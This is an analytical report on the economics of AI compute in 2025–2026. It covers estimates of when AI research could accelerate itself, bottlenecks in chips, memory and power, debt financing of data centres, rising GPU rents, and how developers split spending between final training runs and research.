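Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI research is to accelerating without further growth in human labour or compute. They multiplied three responses: how much algorithms improve with more research effort, how much research effort rises with more capable AI, and how much capability rises with better algorithms. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates on its own.

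They set the first response at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both grown about threefold a year. They used the ECI to estimate the last at 6.5. With these values, the condition holds if each extra ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

Recent gains appear smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, and the effect on research as a whole is likely smaller still because people's work is only one part of it.

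The threshold depends heavily on the assumed rate of software progress. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, with everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. A faster rise in research effort would push it back up, and the growth in coding agents suggests that effort has risen faster. The calculation is too uncertain to show whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

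Crossing it would not guarantee an explosion either. As AI researchers multiplied, a shortage of compute for experiments could make each improvement in capability add less to research. Cunningham and colleagues also think acceleration is more likely at first in areas where computers can check the results, such as software and mathematics.

### Experiments that could measure the limit

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare how much progress they make. Whitfill and Wu's estimates rely on staff and compute levels that companies chose for reasons that may also affect their productivity, a weakness that random allocation would avoid. Such a trial would be expensive, so developers could vary the number of AI agents instead of the number of people. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how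 much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling an input may not reveal much about σ, however. If the inputs have equal weight, doubling labour raises research effort by 33% when σ is 0.5, 41% when it is 1 and 46% when it is 2. Research results vary so much that a trial could easily miss those differences. Larger changes would make the values easier to tell apart. With a tenth of the compute and the same staff, research effort would fall to 18%, 32% or 43% of its original level for the same three values of σ.

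AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast, guessed that with a tenth of the compute they would work at 60% of their original pace, according to Forethought. That is faster than in any of the three cases. If they are right, compute probably has less weight in research than labour does, at least for cuts of that size. A trial could test their guess, but it would have to last long enough for teams to adapt, because a sudden cut would probably slow them more at first than later.

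A trial with small models would also not show whether the methods teams discovered work at larger scales. To find out, a developer would have to test a sample of them in runs close to the size of its largest, which would use the compute that is scarce, according to the objection.

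## What limits the supply of compute

A developer that runs short of compute for research can try to get more chips. The leading developers have added chips faster than the industry has increased production, but they cannot do so indefinitely.

According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI can't yet tell whether this is a real slowdown, chance, or a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Better chips account for part of the growth. Adjusted for inflation, a dollar buys about 1.49 times as much chip performance each year, so spending on chips must be growing about 1.7-fold a year (2.5/1.49).

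The leading developers' budgets are growing much faster, as Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of new chips sold | 2.5-fold |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold |
| Spending on chips, implied by the two rates above | 1.7-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold |

The 2.5-fold rate applies to sales of new chips. The world's total stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will slow towards that rate, to about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, ignoring retired chips.

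### Chips and memory

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the world's AI chips, but other companies make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces the processors on silicon wafers, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, which stores a model's parameters close to the processor and delivers them quickly. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in one package. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that output grows only as fast as the slowest of these steps.

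Packaging was the slowest step in making AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the main shortage, which Epoch AI expects to last through 2027. All three memory makers have sold nearly everything they can produce, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Newer chips also need more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

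Epoch AI estimates that the four big AI chip designers used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor wafers. Wafers were easier to get because designers could outbid phone and PC makers for them. AI chips already use almost all high-bandwidth memory, so giving AI more of it requires new production lines.

Wafers are getting scarcer too, as AI chips move to TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process. In March 2026, Chiam, Xie and Wang reported in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that these wafers were in short supply and that rental prices were rising for chips almost two generations old. Old chips normally get cheaper as better ones arrive, so the price rise is good evidence that buyers couldn't get enough new ones.

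Even so, production is growing quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips (TPUs), shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, double the amount in the second quarter. That is a tenth of all the computing power the industry had sold by the end of 2025. Broadcom shipped about 65% more chips, and the rest of the increase came from a more powerful chip. One supplier can grow this fast partly by taking memory and packaging that others wanted, so the industry's total output cannot be growing at the same rate.

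H100-equivalents also miss improvements in memory, because they measure only arithmetic. Memory heavily affects how fast a chip runs a model. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. One source of faster arithmetic is nearly exhausted. Halving the bits used to store each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, and developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

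### Power and buildings

An AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load. Chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year, and computation per dollar rises at roughly the same rate. A dollar's worth of chips therefore needs about as much electricity as before, and demand for power grows roughly in line with spending. By late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a total power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's peak demand.

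Electricity is a small part of the cost of a data centre. A typical one-gigawatt centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Spread over five years, the initial cost is $7.6 billion a year. Doubling every running cost, including power, would raise the yearly total by only about 11%, so developers can afford to pay far more for power than most other users.

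The harder part is having a site ready when the chips arrive, with a large power connection, permits and finished buildings. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The cut was small, but it was not due to a shortage of money.

Builders have so far kept up well at the largest sites. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, while their cost and power needs doubled every year. Since then, by Epoch AI's count, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months, and the record for electrical capacity has doubled every ten (*AI data centers*). The largest site in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had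 about 200,000 H100-equivalents. By November 2026, its successor, Colossus 2, had 1.5 million.

### Taking a larger share

OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. It grew faster than the world's total capacity because OpenAI took a larger share of that total. Much of the world's AI compute is used for other purposes, such as choosing posts and advertisements for social media, running open-weight models, or generating video. A developer with enough money can rent chips that would otherwise have been used for those purposes.

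Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest developers were using at the end of 2025. The last column is based on an assumed total of 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide, which allows for the months between a chip's sale and its use.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
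| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI's figure is fairly reliable because the company disclosed its electrical capacity, and a separate calculation from its cloud bills gives almost the same result, 1.64 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the figure for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI had an interest in making a rival look short of compute, but what analysts know about Anthropic's largest sites fits the estimate.

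Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) illustrates how long this can continue. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity each year, while the world's total triples. Their share after t years is

share = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The two companies' share of the world's compute would reach 40% after about 2.4 years, 80% after 4.8 and 100% after 5.6. Long before it reached 100%, they would be bidding against Google, Meta and others for chips that earn their owners a good return. If the world's total grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, their share would reach 80% in just under three years.

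Developers already rent compute from one another. For example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

Once the leaders have most of the world's compute, they can grow only as fast as the industry does. For their capacity to keep quadrupling every year, the industry would have to raise its spending about 2.7-fold a year, even if chips kept delivering 1.49 times as much compute per dollar each year, as they do now. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, which Epoch AI considers plausible, spending would have to exceed $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

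### Ordering years in advance

A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. In that time, a developer whose needs grow fourfold a year will come to need about 18 times its present compute. If it orders that much but its needs only triple each year, it will need about 10 times its present compute, and more than 40% of its order will stand idle. A modest error in forecasting demand can therefore waste tens of billions of dollars.

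In a 2025 forecast, Epoch AI argued that this problem would slow the growth of compute. Investors don't know what a much larger system will earn, so they prefer to expand in steps and see the results before paying for the next one. Larger steps take longer:

| Investment in compute | Main task | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
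| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, and these delays add up because each step has to wait for the one before. When Epoch AI made its forecast, OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, and that stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but allowing for longer lead times moved the date to about 2035.

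The forecast depends on investors waiting for results before committing more money, and so far they have waited less than expected. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple what it spent in 2025. Lead times can also shrink. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money to build. Epoch AI accepted that each tenfold increase might add as little as four months to lead times.

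However, the slowest steps in the table are still to come. Investors can pay for a chip factory before they see results from the last data centre, but they can't make it open next year. The memory shortage is an early example of what happens when demand grows faster than suppliers can add capacity.

### The limit on longer training runs

Developers can also increase training compute by using the same chips for longer, and longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But a run that has to finish on a given date can last longer only if it starts earlier, when developers have fewer chips and older methods.

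Suppose a run lasts T years, and a developer's chips and methods together improve at a continuous yearly rate g. If the developer keeps the chips and methods it started with, the run's effective compute is proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. If the developer's compute grows fourfold a year and software progress is threefold, the two together grow 12-fold, so g is ln 12, or about 2.5, and the best run lasts about five months. With tenfold software progress, the best run lasts just over three months. A longer run would produce a worse model than a shorter one that started later.

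These lengths are only rough, because developers can add chips or change some methods partway through a run. But if the largest runs already last three to six months, developers have little left to gain by extending them. Losing a third of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, would cut the yearly rise in training compute from fivefold to about threefold, unless developers added chips faster. If growth in chip supply slowed, longer runs would become worthwhile again and would partly offset the slowdown, but only once. With threefold yearly software progress and no growth in chips, the best length is about 11 months.

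### Who pays for the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from large cloud companies, which have paid for much of it with money from their other businesses. This is getting harder because capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow has grown about 23%. Epoch AI calculated that, on those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, give or take about a quarter. The companies remain profitable because their accounts spread the cost of chips over several years, but to keep increasing their spending they have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

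By June 2026, the same five companies had raised $255 billion from investors, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). The rating agency S&P expects six large cloud companies, including SpaceX, to spend more cash than they receive in both 2026 and 2027 and not to recover until 2029, according to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026).

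The research firm TrendForce predicts that capital spending at nine American and Chinese companies will grow 60% in 2027, to more than $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. If chips keep improving at the present rate, 60% more money would buy about 2.4 times as much new computing power as the year before, almost the same growth as now.

Developers have also found ways to finance chips without paying for them in advance. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centres in the United States, when its sales were running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt linked to the plan and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

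About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders, who can claim the chips if it stops paying. The lenders accepted different levels of risk:

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
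| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold. It also covers any remaining losses for the A1 and A2 lenders, up to a reported $29 billion. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites, where Fluidstack rents the buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The debt for one of these sites, Lake Mariner in New York state, carries 7.75% interest.

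Broadcom's guarantee can be worth at most 2.75 percentage points to lenders. That is the gap between the interest rates on A2 and B, and part of it may reflect the fact that A2 lenders are also repaid first. Paying B's higher rate on all of A2 would cost an extra $660 million a year, while Anthropic's compute bill was $9.9 billion in a single quarter. Higher interest rates alone would therefore hardly slow Anthropic down, but it would have a much bigger problem if lenders refused to lend at all.

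The case study is weaker evidence on that point. Broadcom guaranteed 87% of the money for the chips, so most lenders were trusting Broadcom at least as much as Anthropic. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by the end of 2028. At the cost of the first deal, that would take nearly $700 billion of debt, and Broadcom would have to guarantee about $600 billion of it to cover the same share. Both guarantors also profit from sales of TPUs, so if demand for AI fell, their earnings would suffer just as lenders began to claim on the guarantees.

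In November 2026, the Bank of England similarly warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which made trouble in one area more likely to spread to another. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank put the largest cloud companies' debts and other commitments at more than $4 trillion. The Bank said these could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. Investors had just shown how quickly that could happen. In one week of November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology firms, lost more than $4 trillion of market value, though prices later partly recovered.

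The sell-off doesn't refute the August conclusion. The Bank found that the damage to other markets had been limited, and it expected AI companies to need more finance in 2027. Developers' sales have also grown enough to support more debt. Combined sales at OpenAI and Anthropic rose from an annual rate of $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). So a lack of finance has probably not held back compute so far. It could do so with much less warning than the other limits, though, because lenders can change their minds in weeks, while chip factories and power connections take years to build.

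### What a slowdown would change

Even if spending on chips stopped growing, the stock of compute would still grow, because companies would keep buying chips and the chips would keep improving. If sales follow the current trend through 2026, spending then stays flat, and performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold a year, the world's compute would grow about 1.9-fold in 2027 and 1.7-fold in 2028, without subtracting retired chips. The leading developers are used to much faster growth.

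A financial crash would also take time to affect the supply of compute. Builders would probably finish many of the sites already under construction, so a halt in new loans at the end of 2026 would mainly affect supply from late 2028. Existing chips would keep working even if the developer renting them failed, and under the TPU deal, Broadcom could lease Anthropic's chips to someone else. A crash might therefore change who uses the compute well before it reduced the amount.

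Developers could keep their largest training runs growing by giving them a bigger share of their compute. In its 2025 forecast, Epoch AI thought this could sustain fivefold annual growth in training compute for another one to two years after growth in total compute slowed. The chips would have to come from experiments or from serving customers. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and serving customers. If it had stopped serving customers, it would have doubled its research compute, which is as much as six months of fourfold annual growth would add. But it would also have lost the sales that pay for its chips.

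## What the race for compute shows about the cost of capabilities

Developers outbid one another for chips and pay extra for capacity they can use now, but only part of what they spend on compute goes toward producing a given capability. The rest pays for serving customers, failed experiments and staying ahead of rivals. A company that only wanted to match an existing model might need to spend little on those.

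### How much goes to final training runs

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three developers' spending on research compute with the cost of training the models they released. Two of the developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese companies that published their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Developer | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Other research per $1 of final runs |
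|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total spending from the accounts and estimated the cost of the final runs. They matched each spending period to models released a quarter later, because developers pay for a model's research months before it comes out. They converted each model's training compute into money much as in the earlier estimate for Kimi K2. They assumed H800 chips that ran mostly at 15% to 35% of top speed and cost $1.50 to $3 an hour to rent. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2.2 million at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, and between $1.2 million and $5.6 million across those ranges. Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values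 to see how much the shares could vary.

The OpenAI figure is instead based on press reports of investor documents, which put its 2024 spending at $3 billion on training compute, plus $1 billion a year for research compute whose cost OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research compute $2 billion and the total $5 billion. If it was three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share for final runs 8%. The documents date from September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last months of the year.

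Most of OpenAI's final-run spending went to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $390 million, out of roughly $480 million for all final runs. Even the highest values give $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the research compute bill.

MiniMax's share is the least certain. Nearly half of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers the share to 12.2%, about the same as Z.ai's, but this figure is too low because the total still includes experiments for those models. A separate Epoch AI breakdown puts MiniMax's spending on research compute at $142 million for nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu's figure for twelve months, so their total may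 be too small and the share too high.

The estimates have two other problems. Denain and Wu give two ranges for chip utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The lower range would make that stage about three times as expensive. Z.ai's total also leaves out hardware it owns, so its true share for final runs is probably lower.

These are shares of spending rather than arithmetic, and the two differ because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix faults or wait for the next run. If OpenAI's experiments ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, the 9.6% of spending that went to final runs would have bought about 18% of the arithmetic, which is still a minority. No plausible correction would make final runs the main expense at any of the three companies.

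### Compute and staff

Epoch AI's breakdown compares compute with other costs, as a share of each company's total spending:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |

All three spent at least twice as much on compute as on staff. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of its projections near the end of the year, so they are less reliable than the other two. OpenAI's costs in 2025 look similar. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, they totaled $34 billion, and close to half went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. That fits press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year.

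Compute is therefore the largest cost of developing AI, even for much smaller companies. But a company that spends a large share of its budget on compute may not have needed all that compute to reach its present level of capability.

### The cost of discovery and the cost of replication

A developer at the frontier has to find out what works, but a follower can skip some of that search by reading papers, hearing rumours, studying a rival's model or training on its answers. Even knowing that something is possible helps, because the follower then knows where to look.

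OpenAI's 2024 figures give an upper limit on the saving. A follower that knew exactly what to do could have repeated the final runs for about $0.48 billion instead of $5 billion, a saving of 90%. The bill would be about $0.9 billion if it also had to redo a tenth of OpenAI's other research, and $2.7 billion if it had to redo half.

Spending by the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, suggests a smaller saving. If a follower repeated OpenAI's final runs and spent as much on other research per dollar of final runs as MiniMax did, it would spend about $2.1 billion in total, or $3.9 billion at Z.ai's ratio. The saving would be between about 20% and 60%. A pure imitator might save more, since both companies also do research of their own.

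A follower could save far more by choosing a cheaper model to match. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model for most of 2024, took 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would cost $16 million to $80 million at the utilisation and price assumed earlier for Kimi K2. Epoch AI also estimated that the extra training for OpenAI's first reasoning models took 1% to 30% of the compute used to train their base models. So a follower could have repeated the final training of a reasoning model based on GPT-4o, including the base model, for about $100 million at most, or 2% of OpenAI's research compute bill.

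### Why followers still spend most of their money on experiments

If followers can skip much of the search, final training runs should take a larger share of their research compute. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of copying from Claude on a large scale, fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu conclude that such uncertain figures from three companies aren't enough to confirm or reject the prediction, and they don't explain Z.ai's low share.

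Timing may be part of the explanation. Epoch AI's breakdown puts Z.ai's spending on research compute at $183 million in the first half of 2025, while Denain and Wu put it at $216 million for the whole year to June. If the figures are comparable, spending rose more than fivefold from one half-year to the next. Some of that money probably paid for work on larger models released after the period Denain and Wu examined. A company growing that fast will seem to spend little on final training runs because its experiments are for next year's models.

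Followers also need compute for work other than discovering methods. Even a developer that copies a method perfectly may have to generate its own synthetic data, which takes inference. Published methods seldom work unchanged with different data, chips and model sizes. Moonshot found the instability that threatened Kimi K2 by training a smaller model of its own, and it could not have learned from any paper that its particular design would fail in that way.

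Most followers want to do more than catch up. MiniMax and Z.ai compete with each other and with Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so a model that only matched last year's leader would win them few customers. Part of what they spend on experiments goes toward getting ahead of companies their own size.

### Four reasons to want more chips

Developers might compete for compute for any of four reasons, and each would leave different signs:

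| Reason | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| To train better models | Final runs take much of the budget, and developers with spare chips use them for larger runs |
| To do more research | Experiments take most of the budget, and developers keep their chips even if they have few customers |
| To serve paying users | Demand for chips jumps when usage does, and chips move to developers with more customers |
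| To keep rivals out | Developers hold more chips than they use and won't rent them to competitors |

AI companies appear to spend more on compute for research than for final training runs, though the two overlap because most research is meant to improve a later model. Anthropic spent about $6 billion in the first half of 2026 on compute for purposes other than serving customers. If its final runs took the same share of that as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, they cost $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion, or 6% to 15% of its total compute spending.

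Anthropic also tells investors that it is betting on research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company uses the prospectus for its share sale to describe a plan to have AI improve AI, and warns that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

These figures show where most of the compute goes, but not why a developer buys its next chip, which it could use differently from the average one.

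### The rise in rental prices

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Until late 2025, most people in the industry had expected rents to fall as Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps developers find chips to rent, reported that providers had already booked out all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

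The timing suggests that serving users was a large part of the cause. Anthropic's annual rate of sales rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, as programmers adopted its coding agent, Claude Code. Image and video generators were also using far more compute, as were services that run open-weight models.

But developers had also raised a lot of money, some of which they would have spent on research. SemiAnalysis notes that H100s can be the best value for training, while the largest models run best on newer machines, so some of the demand for H100s probably came from training. Supply also tightened, because higher memory prices made servers more expensive and some operators delayed or cancelled new clusters.

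Large developers mostly rent chips on four- or five-year contracts, so the one-year rental price mainly reflects how hard it is for everyone else to find chips. The leading developers affected that price indirectly by renewing their old H100 contracts, which kept those chips off the market.

Prices stayed high through the autumn. In October, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour according to one index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). These measures differ from SemiAnalysis's, so they don't show exactly how much prices had risen since March.

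The shortage did not extend to every chip. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks advertised prices for chips in three age groups. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour for chips released since 2024 and from $1.35 to $1.60 for those released from 2020 to 2023. For older chips, it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of chips on offer changed during this period, which probably exaggerates the rise for the newest group, but buyers clearly wanted some chips more than others.

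Competition for chips raises rents, which makes a given capability more expensive without changing how much compute it takes. Pre-training Kimi K2 would use about 2.4 million H100-hours at any price. That would cost $4.1 million at the October 2025 rate, $5.6 million at the March rate and $6.6 million at $2.74 an hour.

### Anthropic's usage limits

In early 2026, Anthropic could not meet demand for Claude. It limited paying customers' usage at busy times, and OpenAI responded by saying it would double its own usage limits, as Axios reported. Anthropic also scheduled training around the busiest hours. Training can be delayed until the evening, but customers who can't get an answer may switch to a competitor.

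A developer needs enough chips to serve its customers at the busiest hour, and researchers can use many of those chips for the rest of the day. This helps explain how research can take a large share of compute even when customer demand is high.

Extra chips for customers were also very profitable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion. Less than a third of its compute bill went to serving customers, so each dollar spent that way brought in more than $5.40, compared with about $1.70 in 2025, though the accounts behind the two numbers may not be fully comparable. A company that earns that much from serving customers and is turning some of them away can afford to pay well above the usual rent.

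Anthropic's behaviour doesn't look like an attempt to keep chips from its rivals. Amodei said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute, and signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a while than take that risk. In *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, Albergotti (2026) reported in April 2026 that several other developers had come to worry they had bought too little, and that OpenAI had closed its video generator, Sora, to free compute for other work. People were using Sora, so OpenAI must have had a more valuable use for the chips, but we can't tell from the closure whether that was research or serving other customers.

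OpenAI has come closer to using compute to hurt a competitor. It advertised its lead over Anthropic to investors and raised its usage limits just as Anthropic was cutting back. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis warned that Anthropic might have to settle for worse chips because OpenAI was reserving the best supply. But a company would sign the same long contracts just to serve its customers. OpenAI also had only about 11% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, too little to corner the market, and buying more chips than it could use would have raised the price it paid for them.

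### Why xAI rented Colossus 1 to a competitor

In May 2026, SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a discount for the first two months, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. The full term would bring SpaceX nearly $45 billion, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. The rent comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, more than the roughly $2.5 billion a quarter that SpaceX's AI business had been losing.

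SpaceX rented a whole data centre to a rival, which a developer trying to keep rivals out is unlikely to do. It kept some leverage because it could take the chips back at 90 days' notice, but it evidently valued the rent more than the harm it could do to the rival by refusing to rent.

The lease also suggests that more chips don't automatically mean better models. xAI had carried out the largest training run then known, for Grok 4, and could have used Colossus 1 for more training or research. Its managers thought leasing the chips to Anthropic was worth more. xAI apparently lacked something else, such as customers or enough promising research to fill the data centre. This evidence is weaker because xAI didn't give up its best machines. It was expanding Colossus 2 at the time and kept most of that site for itself.

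*Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, said the company would use Colossus 1 for inference. The chips moved from a developer with fewer customers to one that was turning customers away, as we would expect if serving users was driving demand for compute.

The price supports the same conclusion. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. If the whole $15 billion a year were for that site, Anthropic would be paying about $5.70 per H100-equivalent an hour, more than twice the March price of a one-year H100 contract. At the March price, the same money would rent about 730,000 H100-equivalents. Part of the payment covers Colossus 2, so the premium is smaller than this, but Epoch AI also thinks Anthropic may be paying far above the usual rate.

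The need to serve users therefore best explains the scramble for chips in 2026, although Anthropic used most of its compute for research in the first half of that year. Neither use implies that the compute needed for a given capability was rising.

### How rivalry raises spending

Rivalry can make developers spend more than a given capability requires, even when nobody is hoarding chips. The economist John Sutton explained how in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is money a company can't recover if it leaves the market. Technology determines exogenous sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest workable factory. Companies choose endogenous sunk costs, such as spending on research and advertising, to make buyers prefer their products to a competitor's.

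In a simple version of Sutton's model, N companies with equally good products share a market with total sales of S. Each earns S/N² before paying for quality. A company that improves its product takes sales from the others, so each keeps spending until another dollar on quality would bring in less than a dollar. If the cost of quality rises as quality to the power β, each company spends

F = (2S/β) × (N − 1)²/N³

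Suppose there are three companies and β is 3, so doubling quality costs eight times as much. Each company then spends about 10% of the market's total sales on quality, or about $1 billion in a $10 billion market. If the market grows to $100 billion, each spends about $10 billion, even though no product has become harder to make.

A larger market does not support a fourth company either. Companies can stay in business only if F is no more than S/N², which works out as (N − 1)²/N ≤ β/2. Market size, S, cancels out, and with β at 3 the limit is three companies. By contrast, if the only sunk cost were a fixed $1 billion to enter, a $10 billion market would support three companies and a $100 billion market would support ten.

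Some of the extra spending benefits buyers. In the example, products become about 2.2 times as good when the market grows tenfold. But each of the three companies pays separately for much the same improvement, and spends most of its earnings keeping level with the other two. They would all make more money if they all spent less, but any company that cut back alone would lose sales.

Sutton's argument applies to research spending because once a developer has paid for its experiments and final run, it can sell the model to any number of customers without repeating them. Compute for serving customers is different because it grows with usage, and a developer can stop renting those chips if demand falls.

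Small developers' spending roughly fits the theory. In Epoch AI's figures for 2025, Anthropic spent $0.91 on research compute for each dollar of sales, MiniMax $2.70 and Z.ai $6.80. A competitive model requires a large outlay however few people buy it, so smaller companies have to spend more relative to their sales. This is weak support, though, because young companies in any industry tend to spend ahead of their sales.

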